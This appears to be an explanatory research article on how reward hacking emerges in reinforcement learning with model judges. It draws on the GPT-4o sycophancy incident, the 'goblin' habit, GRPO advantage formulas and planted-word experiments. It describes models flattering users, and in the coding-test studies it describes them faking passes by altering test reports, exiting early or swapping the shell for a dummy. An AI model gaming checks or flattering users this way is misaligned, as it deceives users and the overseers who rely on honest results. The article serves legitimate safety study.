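# When Reward Hacking Emerges in Reinforcement Learning from Model Feedback

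## What is reward hacking when a model gives the reward?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a scorer rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Reward hacking happens when the score rises while the quality it should measure stays flat or drops. In mathematics and programming, a rule or a test can often supply the score. Most chatbot requests have no such test, so developers use a second model to rate the responses, and training then rewards any responses that this model overrates.

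### Two cases from production

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, along with other changes such as new uses of memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, the company believes that these changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had held sycophancy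 (telling users what they want to hear) in check. OpenAI does not single out the thumbs signal as the cause. It says only that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

Before launch, offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though a few expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI's trials with users count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so they are poorly suited to detecting a model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings.

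In the second, better-documented case, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onward developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

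Training applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which some playful responses that earned high rewards contained a goblin, goblins became more common in the model's output, and later training used some of that output as examples to imitate. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and also mentioned goblins.

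Neither account specifies what computed the scores. Users don't rate answers during training, so the 2025 scores presumably came from a model fitted to past thumbs ratings, while the Nerdy reward could have come from any kind of scorer. The cases also differ in harm. Sycophancy made answers worse, while a single goblin in an answer, as OpenAI concedes, may be harmless or even charming. In both cases, though, training had a main reward for doing the task well and, intended or not, a side reward for something else, which affected how the product behaved.

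### Where the score comes from

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A rollout is one response that trainers sample from the policy and score. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts with a thermostat whose reward is based directly on the temperature: it earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. In the setup Lambert describes, a language model's reward is usually a single number for a whole response, and it comes from another model's estimate of what people like. Trainers can't tell from this number which sentence earned it, so if a good answer opens with a compliment, the update reinforces the compliment too.

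The oldest kind of model feedback is the reward model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how one is built. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single score, and train it so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one people chose. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding a constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. In one of the survey's examples, the prompt asks who the South African president is. The rejected answer is "Jacob Zuma"; the preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change and that it is good to check. The preferred answer is more up to date, but it is also longer and more careful in tone, and the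 label shows only that people preferred it. A reward model has to learn from many such pairs how much each feature counts, and it can get the proportions wrong.

A judge is a general language model used without a separate fitting step. It receives the prompt, the response and some instructions, and returns a score or a verdict. This costs less than human labeling, but Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that the training target is then one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

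With a rubric checker, someone writes a list of criteria for the prompt, and a judge marks each as met or not. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses one call to the judge for all the criteria, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. With three criteria of weight 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets the first and the last earns four sixths of the maximum. The list narrows the judge's discretion, but a model still decides whether each criterion is met. The paper therefore tracks how many criteria the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge rejects.

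The policy can also score its own answers. Trainers sample many answers to a question and reward those that match the majority, or they reward answers to which the policy assigns high confidence. This needs no labels and no second model, but under majority voting, a policy that gives the same wrong answer every time receives full reward.

Rewards from rules and unit tests differ from all of these because no model judges the response. A program compares the final answer with a known one or runs the submitted code against tests. Such rewards can still be exploited. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained models in coding environments with three known holes: code could define an object that counts as equal to anything, quit with a success signal before the tests ran, or alter the test report to read "passed". Each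 produces a false pass, a response that fails the task but still gets the reward. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, tried to build tests that no single trick would beat. One of their models learned to replace the system's command shell with a dummy program that always reports success.

Much of the clearest evidence on reward hacking comes from coding environments, but generalizing from it to model judges requires care. A trick against a unit test usually works completely or not at all, and anyone who reads the code can spot it. A model judge's bias toward a confident tone raises many scores slightly, and it is harder to spot because good answers are often confident too.

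### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes, and the true reward is the quality the designers want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy is hackable if one policy can have a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

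Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores one and cleaning the other two rooms scores zero. The owner would prefer the two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, but becomes hackable once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, then averages half a point on the proxy, while one that always cleans the kitchen scores zero despite earning the owner a full point. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all policies that may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. Language models sample their responses at random, so for practical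 purposes every reward worth training on is hackable.

This shows only that hacking is possible, not that a given run will find it. The definition deliberately assumes nothing about the path training takes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) ties the term more closely to an actual run by comparing the outcome with a starting policy. The proxy must track the true reward under that policy's behavior, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. This threshold is strict enough that a chatbot whose quality rises and then loses half of the gain would not count as hacking, although its developers would surely want to know about the decline.

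For language models a definition by trend is more useful. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

judge score = true reward + bias + noise

The bias term is the part of the judge's score that comes from things other than quality, such as length, flattery or self-praise. Noise is the error that would change if the judge scored the same response again. Noise slows learning, but the policy can't exploit it because it favors no particular behavior. Training can amplify bias because bias does favor particular behaviors. On this account, reward hacking is a stretch of training in which the average bias term grows while the average true reward stays flat or falls.

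The definition also separates hacking from overfitting, which newcomers often confuse with it. An overfit model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert notes that a policy that over-optimizes does get better at earning the proxy reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the proxy measures the wrong thing.

Nobody can observe the true reward directly, so experiments use a better check in its place. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* grades the same responses with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family, and looks for the point where their scores diverge. If one judge is always more generous, its scores will be higher throughout, but that constant difference cannot make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. The stronger judge is still a model and makes its own errors. If both judges share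 a weakness, their scores will rise together and the hacking will go undetected.

### One step of training

Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). At each step, the trainer samples a group of responses to a prompt from the current policy, and the judge scores each one. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the spread of the group's scores. The trainer then updates the policy to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

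Suppose four responses have true qualities of 7, 6, 6 and 5 out of ten, and the judge adds two points for flattery, which only the second contains. The scores are then 7, 8, 6 and 5, with an average of 6.5. Training now reinforces the flattering response most, because it scores 1.5 points above average, even though its true quality is only average. The best response is still reinforced, but it scores only half a point above average instead of a full point. If the judge had added two points to all four, the average would also have risen by two and training would not have changed, so a bias matters only when it affects some responses in the group more than others.

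In this example, the same update strengthens both flattery and quality. It is not obvious from the judge's flaw alone which gains more over hundreds of steps.

### The same flaw, different outcomes

Hacking may have consequences beyond bad answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that models that learned to hack their coding tests also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations, including through sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. It is unclear how general this is. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports more deception in two OpenAI models after training on reward hacking, with one exception among the evaluations. Golechha and colleagues, who set out to reproduce the Anthropic experiments, found hacking in many runs but wider misbehavior in only some, and Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially none. All of these results concern coding, where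 tests or other programs usually decide the reward, so they don't establish what happens when a policy learns to please a judge.

Theory gives reason to expect hacking nearly everywhere. Lambert calls over-optimization unavoidable when the reward is a learned model. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go further than the result about hackable proxies. They assume that quality has more dimensions than any evaluation covers, that effort is limited, and that training shifts behavior toward what the evaluation measures, and they prove that an optimized system then puts less effort than it ideally should into the uncovered dimensions. But the proof only compares an end state with an ideal. It doesn't establish when a run must reach that end state, and a system can fall short of the ideal while still doing better than when it began.

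In actual training runs, hacking appears in some settings and not in others. Pan and colleagues (2022) built flawed proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, and Skalse and colleagues counted hacking in five of them. Working with language models, Wang, Hao and colleagues gave a judge one deliberate bias at a time and saw hacking in six of eight combinations of bias and dataset. A bonus for phrases of blessing led to hacking on medical questions but not on instruction-following tasks, and a bonus for a particular format had the opposite result.

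Hacking emerges just as unevenly when unit tests give the reward. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned four models on invented documents that described the three holes in their coding environment, then trained them in that environment without mentioning the holes again. Both Olmo models learned to hack in each of two runs, but OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models did not. When the prompt also described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack, although the larger GPT-OSS model did not do so consistently across the project. Yet Yudelson and Ivanov found that the larger GPT-OSS model discovered hacks fairly easily in their more varied environments, without documents or hints. Their other model, Kimi K2.5, hacked in some of those environments but never found the exploit in one of them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning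 failed outright to elicit hacking in experiments with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters.

Comparisons across laboratories change many things at once, so Prime Intellect, an AI company, rewarded a model for using an arbitrary word, such as "silver," in a controlled task and varied the other conditions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulates training as a choice among points drawn from bell curves. The points represent correct responses, hacks that the checker accepts, and responses that it rejects. With the checker's initial acceptance rate and the initial share of hacks held fixed, moving only the rejected responses changed when hacking emerged in the simulation and whether it emerged at all.

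## How does training turn a rare exploit into a habit?

GRPO compares responses within a group, so whether training reinforces an exploit depends on the other responses as well as on the judge's flaw. The same flaw can therefore have little effect in one run and lead to widespread exploitation in another.

### The advantage formula

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, computes the advantage of a rollout as

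advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation (SD) measures how far the rewards typically lie from their mean. An earlier method, PPO, trains a second network about the size of the policy to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's mean instead. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model. GRPO therefore began with model feedback, although many later users pair it with rules or tests. The examples below use groups of eight, a common size.

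The formula reinforces an exploit only under three conditions, the first of which is that the policy samples it. If 1% of responses contain the exploit, about 8% of groups of eight include at least one example. If 0.1% do, fewer than 1% of groups include one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an idealized version of GRPO in which a behavior that starts at zero probability stays there. Language models give almost any string some tiny probability, so in practice what matters is whether the exploit appears during the run.

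The exploit must also make the rewards within a group differ. If all eight rewards are equal, each one equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. When a response passes with probability p, a group of eight is silent with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. They calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, based on the rates at which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved about 215,000 math problems. The policy learns nothing about an exploit from a group if none of the responses contains it, all of them do, or the judge gives no credit for it.

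Finally, differences in the main reward must not be so large that they obscure the difference the exploit makes. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) lists the same three conditions, based on the planted-word runs. How much this last condition matters depends on whether the exploit earns extra reward on top of the task score or earns the task score itself without the model doing the task.

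### A bonus added to the task score

Suppose the reward combines a task score V with a bonus H:

r = (1 − w)V + wH

V is 1 if the response passes the task and 0 if it fails. H is 1 if the response contains the favored feature, such as a certain word. The bonus's weight is w. In this example, w is 0.1 and one response in a group of eight earns the bonus.

| Group of eight | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
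| All fail | bonus response 0.1; seven others 0 | bonus response +2.65; others −0.38 |
| All pass | bonus response 1.0; seven others 0.9 | bonus response +2.65; others −0.38 |
| Half pass, including the bonus response | bonus response 1.0; three other passes 0.9; four failures 0 | bonus response +1.16; other passes +0.94; failures −1.00 |
| Half pass, and the bonus response fails | four passes 0.9; bonus response 0.1; three other failures 0 | passes +1.00; bonus response −0.83; other failures −1.05 |

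When all eight responses have the same task score and one also gets a bonus of w, the standard deviation of their rewards is w × √7/8, or 0.331w. Dividing w by this gives the response with the bonus a lead of 3.02 units of advantage. Because w cancels, a bonus that makes up a thousandth of the total reward gives the same lead as one that makes up half of it. The only exception comes from the tiny constant that implementations usually add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

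The bonus gives a much smaller lead if half of all responses pass the task, independently of the bonus. The task then contributes 0.9² × 0.25 = 0.2025 to the variance (the square of the SD), while the bonus contributes only about 0.001. The SD is about 0.45, so passing the task gives a lead of 2 over an otherwise equal response, while the bonus gives a lead of 0.1/0.45, or about 0.22. That is one fourteenth of the bonus's lead in groups where all responses pass or all fail.

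In the last row of the table, training makes the response with the bonus less likely because it failed the task. The bonus gains only on average, because it occurs in passes as often as in failures, and the mean of +1.16 and −0.83 is about +0.17. So a main reward that still varies between responses slows the spread of a harmless bonus but doesn't stop it.

Training discourages the exploit only if using it lowers the rest of the reward by more than the bonus adds. With w = 0.1, a response that earns the bonus gains 0.1 and loses 0.9 times any drop in its chance of passing. The exploit therefore reduces the expected reward if it lowers that chance by more than about 11 percentage points. If the policy already fails every time, the exploit can't lower its chance of passing, so nothing offsets the bonus.

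In standard GRPO, the squared advantages in a group average exactly one unless all its rewards are equal. Each such group therefore has the same total learning signal, and the parts of the reward contribute to it according to how much they vary. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for very large groups. If the parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between each part and the advantage equals that part's SD divided by the SD of the total reward. In the half-passing example, this correlation is about 0.07 for the bonus and over 0.99 for the task.

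A side reward can also outweigh the main one. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, giving equal nominal weight to BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and a readability score. In the run for which they plot the spread of both rewards, readability varied more. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate judge preferred its translations to those of the untrained model only 35.6% of the time. One response scored 0.99 for readability even though it was an English sentence with no Japanese. The weights developers assign to rewards can therefore be a poor guide to what training will favor.

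### Without the division

Some trainers don't divide by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* because the division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always or almost never gets right. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the group's mean.

In the bonus example, the lead then equals the weight w. It is 0.1 in all four rows of the table, and halving the weight halves the lead. Only the competing signal changes. Passing the task gives a lead of 0.9 in a mixed group and no lead when all attempts pass or all fail. A flat main reward no longer magnifies the bonus, but it can still make hacking easier, because the exploit doesn't reduce the task reward and random differences in task success don't obscure its effect.

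Within a single group, though, the division scales every part of the reward by the same factor, so leaving it out doesn't help a main reward that varies less than a side reward. In the translation experiments, the Llama model trained with Dr. GRPO did somewhat better in Japanese than the one trained with GRPO, with a preference rate of 42.6%, but somewhat worse in Chinese (28.3% against 33.2%).

This choice affects how to interpret other experiments. Prime Intellect explains its planted-word runs by a small budget of learning signal, which moves to the bonus when the task offers nothing to learn. Standard GRPO has such a budget. But Prime Intellect's *Bring Your Own Algorithms*, a page of documentation for its training software, gives the default as subtracting the mean without dividing, and the company did not report which setting those runs used. If they used the default, the formula alone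 does not explain why a flat task score would speed up hacking. Part of the reason could be that the exploit lowers the task score, which can't happen when that score is flat. Common optimizers such as Adam might also restore some of the magnification, because they rescale updates by the recent size of the gradient.

The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used training library, describes an intermediate option of subtracting the group mean but dividing by the SD of the whole batch, which contains many prompts. In a group where every response passes, a response with a bonus would then keep a small lead as long as other prompts in the batch still had mixed results.

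For ordinary task rewards, dividing by the SD may matter less than the extreme cases suggest. GRPO multiplies reward differences by one over the SD, and *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked this factor over five training runs with groups of eight. For yes-or-no rewards, it ranges from 2 for an even split to 3.02 for a single success or a single failure. Among groups whose rewards differed, it averaged 2.84 on the hardest prompts, 17% more than the 2.43 on easy ones. The effect is large in the bonus example because the only reward difference left in the group is a tenth of the usual size, and the division scales it up to full size.

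### A false pass

A false pass works differently. A judge that checks an answer against a reference usually accepts or rejects it, so an accepted exploit earns what a correct answer earns and no more. Let q be the share of the group that the judge accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the advantage of an accepted response in a group of eight as

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

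When computing the SD, Lyu and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by seven rather than by eight, as in the bonus example. With their convention, the leads of 3.02 and 0.22 become 2.83 and 0.21.

An accepted response has an advantage of about 1.9 at q = 0.2 and about 0.7 at q = 0.64. These values of q are close to the acceptance rates that Lyu and colleagues measured early in training on hard and easy math problems, respectively. Without the division, the advantage is 1 − q, or 0.8 and 0.36, so the ratio between the two falls only from 2.7 to 2.2. Most of the advantage of a false pass on hard tasks therefore comes from the scarcity of other accepted answers, and the division adds relatively little.

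Judges rarely accept an exploit every time. If a judge accepts it at rate a, its average advantage is proportional to

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

The sign is positive when the judge accepts the exploit more often than it accepts the policy's responses on average. If a phrase fools the judge half the time and the judge accepts 20% of responses overall, the formula gives +0.75 and training reinforces the phrase. If the judge accepts 64% overall, the formula gives −0.29 and training suppresses the phrase, even though it still fools the judge half the time.

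Task difficulty therefore affects the two kinds of exploit differently. This comparison is derived from the formulas above, not from an experiment. On a saturated task, where nearly every response earns full marks, an added bonus has its maximum lead under standard GRPO, while a false pass has almost nothing to gain. If seven of eight responses pass, a false pass among them has an advantage of 0.35, and if all eight pass, it has none. On a task that the policy nearly always fails, both kinds of exploit gain a large advantage. A lone false pass among seven rejected responses has an advantage of 2.47, the same as a lone bonus under the same convention. Moderately difficult tasks limit the bonus more than the false pass, which still has an advantage of 0.94 when the judge accepts half the group.

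Judges that give graded scores blur this distinction. If a good honest answer typically earns eight out of ten and a flattering one earns ten, flattery works as a bonus even though the judge reports a single number. A saturated task should therefore stop only exploits that can't outscore a good answer.

### Why an imperfect checker can still teach the task

A checker can pass some wrong responses without corrupting training. Rad and colleagues describe a checker by the rate at which it accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In their model, the total share of wrong responses shrinks when this difference is positive and grows when it is negative. When they corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model training on Python tasks, its accuracy rose or fell as predicted. They conclude that noise in a checker slows learning without changing where it ends.

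*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines weak unit tests whose errors nobody had planted. The tests accepted too many programs but still distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones on average, and training did not amplify false passes. The share of false passes gradually fell in one of the three families studied and stayed flat in the other two.

An average over all wrong answers can hide an exploit that works. Suppose 20% of responses are correct, 5% use a trick that the checker always accepts, and 75% are ordinary errors that it always rejects. The checker accepts every correct response and only one in sixteen wrong ones, so the difference between its two acceptance rates is 0.94. Yet the trick earns the same reward as a correct answer, so training makes both more common and ordinary errors rarer. The trick then makes up a growing share of the wrong answers, and the checker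 accepts a larger fraction of them even though it hasn't changed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also warns against relying on averages, because in runs that looked harmless overall, close to half of the reward for false passes went to programs with real bugs.

The trick and a correct answer earn the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one becomes a habit. In the model by Rad and colleagues, when several kinds of response earn full reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. In the example, correct answers would win because they start at 20%, compared with 5% for the trick. On a harder task where correct answers start at 1%, the same trick would win. Real correct answers can take many forms while a trick may have only one, which would help the trick, but the model suggests why an exploit's frequency relative to that of correct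 answers matters.

The length of the exploit may matter too. Liu and colleagues point out that the original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each response, which gives larger updates to short responses when the advantage is positive. A response of a few words that falsely passes would therefore be reinforced more strongly than a worked solution of several hundred.

### Slow, then fast, then flat

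Suppose rewards in a group differ only because some responses contain an exploit. For yes-or-no rewards, Bay and Yearick show that the size of a group's update depends on the standard deviation (SD) of its rewards, even though the advantage formula divides by that SD. In a group of eight, a lone exploit has a large advantage of 2.65, but there is only one such response to learn from. The update is the average difference between responses with and without the exploit, multiplied by the SD, which is 0.33 in this case. With four exploits, each has an advantage of only 1, but the multiplier rises to its maximum of 0.5. With zero or eight exploits, the multiplier is zero. Without the division, the multiplier is the square of the SD, which falls faster as exploits become rare or nearly universal.

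The probability of a behavior is also harder to move when it is close to zero or one. Rad and colleagues combine the two effects in a growth law. They derive it for correct answers and a perfect checker, but the mathematics is the same for any behavior that alone earns the reward:

speed of growth ∝ [x(1 − x)]^(3/2)

The exploit spreads fastest when half of the responses contain it. At 10%, it spreads at about a fifth of that speed, and at 1%, at less than a hundredth. Solving the equation shows that moving from 1% to 10% takes a third longer than moving from 10% to 90%, and moving from 0.1% to 1% takes four times as long as moving from 10% to 90%. Moving from 90% to 99% takes as long as moving from 1% to 10%.

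The law assumes very large groups. Small groups make the beginning even slower, because most of them contain no example of a rare exploit. Bay and Yearick calculate that groups of eight provide 54% of the learning signal of very large groups when the exploit's share is 5%, and about a quarter when it is 1%.

Prime Intellect observed a similar curve in its planted-word runs, where a rule awarded the bonus. The share of responses containing the word stayed near zero, then climbed to about half over roughly 20 steps, and kept rising until nearly every response included it. The variance of the bonus within groups peaked within two steps of when the share passed 50% for good, then fell back toward zero as the word became nearly universal. A developer who tracks only how often an exploit occurs could therefore see almost nothing for most of a run and then have little time to react.

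The curve fits exploits that are either present or absent. Answer length and confidence of tone vary by degree, so some responses can still be longer or more confident than others after all of them have shifted. The variance in these traits therefore need not vanish, and their growth need not level off in the same way.

The original GRPO objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which can limit how far the probability of earning the reward rises but doesn't reverse the rise. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of success under GRPO settles above that of this reference model. Success in the proof means earning the reward, so the result covers false passes as well as correct answers.

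These formulas treat each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. Reinforcing an exploit on one prompt can therefore make it more likely on others, as happened when OpenAI's goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. A trick that works everywhere may also benefit more from shared weights than honest solutions, because its updates all push the weights in the same direction, while different problems need different solutions.

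Once an exploit appears in every response, the same arithmetic makes it hard to remove. Training then neither reinforces nor discourages it. If developers subtract a fixed penalty for the exploit, all eight rewards fall by the same amount and every advantage stays the same. The penalty starts to work only when the policy writes a response without the exploit, which by then is rare.

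## What happens when the main reward is saturated, stuck or out of reach?

If every response in a group earns the same main reward, even a tiny side reward determines which responses training reinforces. In May 2026, Prime Intellect looked for this effect in real training runs. The company planted a useless exploit in a writing task and varied how a program scored the task.

### A secret bonus for the word "silver"

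The policy was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open-weight model. One prompt asked for a short text about the benefits of exercise and listed nine requirements. The text had to have exactly five sentences of 8 to 15 words, each starting with a different letter and containing a word of at least five letters. It had to use at least 20 different words, none more than three times, and include "energy" at least twice, with no commas or capital letters. A program computed the main reward by checking these requirements and also gave a bonus to any response containing "silver", which the prompt never mentioned.

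The total reward was a weighted sum of task score and bonus, as in the previous section's example, but the company did not publish the weight on the bonus. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 responses per step. One run took half an hour and cost $0.64.

For the main comparison, Prime Intellect kept the prompt and the bonus fixed. It changed only which requirements counted and how they combined into a task score.

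| Task score | Course of the task score | Step at which half the responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if the response meets every requirement | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if the response meets any requirement | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

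The exploit took over sooner in all three runs with a flat task score, whether the task was trivial or practically impossible. Moderate difficulty in the fourth run delayed the exploit but did not stop it. Such a delay may always be temporary, because a moderately difficult task becomes easy as the policy improves. The task score in that run reached 0.95, which left little to learn.

The company reports one number per configuration and no repeats with different random seeds, so we can't tell from the table alone how much of the difference is chance. The first three runs give a rough estimate. Their task scores hardly varied, so responses differed almost only in the bonus, and a constant score cancels out of the advantage whatever its level. These runs should have followed nearly the same course, yet they crossed the halfway mark at steps 38, 47 and 51. If chance can produce a spread of 13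 steps, the seven steps between 51 and 58 could also be chance. Only the run that took 77 steps is clearly different. It took 19 steps longer than the other run with an improvable task, although the other run's task score rose more.

### The rule against the letter "v"

In another run, Prime Intellect added a requirement that no word contain the letter "v". Any response with the exploit broke this rule, since "silver" contains a "v", but the company reports that the rule helped the exploit. So many English words contain a "v" that the rule limited how high the task score could go. Once that score stopped rising, the company argues, the model could only increase its reward through the bonus.

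This explanation is incomplete, because as long as the main reward differs between responses in a group, it competes with the bonus, even if its average has stopped rising. Some responses presumably still avoided the letter while others did not.

A simpler explanation is that adding "silver" rarely lost the policy much reward, even though it broke the rule against "v". A text about exercise that meets the length requirements has 40 to 75 words and easily includes "have", "improve" or "every". Once a response has broken the rule, adding "silver" loses nothing more. Even in a response without any "v", the penalty could be too small to outweigh the bonus. If the task score averages ten requirements, breaking one lowers the task's share of the reward by a tenth, and a bonus worth more than an eleventh of the total reward outweighs that loss. A rule deters an exploit only if the policy would otherwise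 have obeyed the rule and breaking it loses more reward than the exploit earns.

### How rare can an exploit be?

Prime Intellect's first runs used an open request for a story about an ancient forest, with no list of requirements. Each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Steps until half the responses contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
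| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The company concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, and that rare exploits are only slower. It estimates that for initial shares above 1%, each doubling saves three to five steps. That estimate rests on very few runs, since "whisper" was past the halfway mark before training began. Between "midnight" and "forgotten", a doubling saved about three steps.

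Prime Intellect also describes the relationship as flatter below 1%, but its figures suggest that it is steeper. "Ocean" started with less than a third of the share of "midnight" and took 26 steps longer. "Tuesday" started with half the share of "copper" and took at least 55 steps longer. The growth law by Rad and colleagues also predicts a steep rise, with a word starting at 0.16% taking about three times as long to reach 50% as one starting at 1.56%. In these runs it took more than five times as long, perhaps because small groups seldom contain a rare word.

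The initial shares of the rarest words are uncertain. All six percentages match whole numbers of responses out of 640, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One more or one fewer occurrence would change their order.

The claim that no behavior is rare enough to be safe is also too strong. Each of these words appeared at least once before training, and a 100-step run samples only 12,800 responses. A one-in-a-million behavior has about a 1% chance of appearing at all in such a run. Production runs sample far more responses, so they can turn up much rarer exploits.

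Rewarding a word sometimes changed the rest of the story too. As "Tuesday" spread, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" rose by 12. "River", "whisper", "ocean", "midnight" and "sword" also became more common, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. Prime Intellect thinks the policy began to write a different kind of story because a weekday suits an adventure better than a fairy tale. "Copper" produced almost no such shifts, because a copper key or copper-colored leaves fit into the usual story. A developer looking for unexplained changes in vocabulary might therefore notice the "Tuesday" exploit but miss the "copper" one.

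As the previous section described, the bonus's variance peaked when between 34% and 58% of responses contained "silver". This peak adds little independent evidence about the cause, because the variance of any yes-or-no reward is largest when half of the responses earn it.

### Instructions in the system prompt

Prime Intellect also tested adding a system message to the prompt. One version told the model not to write about metals or metallic colors, without mentioning "silver". Another allowed it to optimize for any scoring patterns.

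| System message | Takeoff, 1B model | Takeoff, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | step 64 | step 66 |
| Don't write about metals | step 41 | step 53 |
| May optimize for scoring patterns | step 51 | none within 100 steps |

The ban on metals sped up the exploit in both models. Prime Intellect suggests that naming metals makes related words more likely, and that small models handle the "do not" poorly. If so, the instruction raised the exploit's initial frequency. Counting "silver" under each message before training would have tested this, but the company did not report such a count. Golechha and colleagues saw a comparable effect with coding tests, where models hacked more readily when a prompt described and forbade the hacks.

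Permission to optimize for scoring patterns had opposite effects in the two models, so we can conclude little from one run each. Prime Intellect also says the larger model's slower hacking supports its theory, because a larger model has more capacity to learn the task. Without a system message, however, the difference was two steps.

### How the runs computed advantages

Prime Intellect explains all of these results by a limited budget of learning signal. As the previous section noted, standard GRPO creates such a budget by dividing by the standard deviation (SD), but the company's training software skips that step by default. The "silver" runs probably used that default, unless the company changed it after May. Prime Intellect uses the same software for its hosted training service, and the runs' learning rate matches the default in its *Advanced Configurations*.

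Another feature of the software could create a similar budget. According to Prime Intellect's *Algorithms*, a guide to the software, the trainer by default assembles a batch, discards responses with zero advantage without replacing them, and averages the loss over the remaining tokens. Suppose a batch of 128 responses consists of 16 groups of eight, the task score doesn't vary within any group, and one response contains "silver". The trainer drops the other 15 groups because their rewards don't differ, so the group with "silver" supplies the entire average. If all responses have about the same length, that group counts 16 times as much as it would if the other 15 had stayed in. When the task score varies within every group, all 16 stay in and the bonus has less weight in the average.

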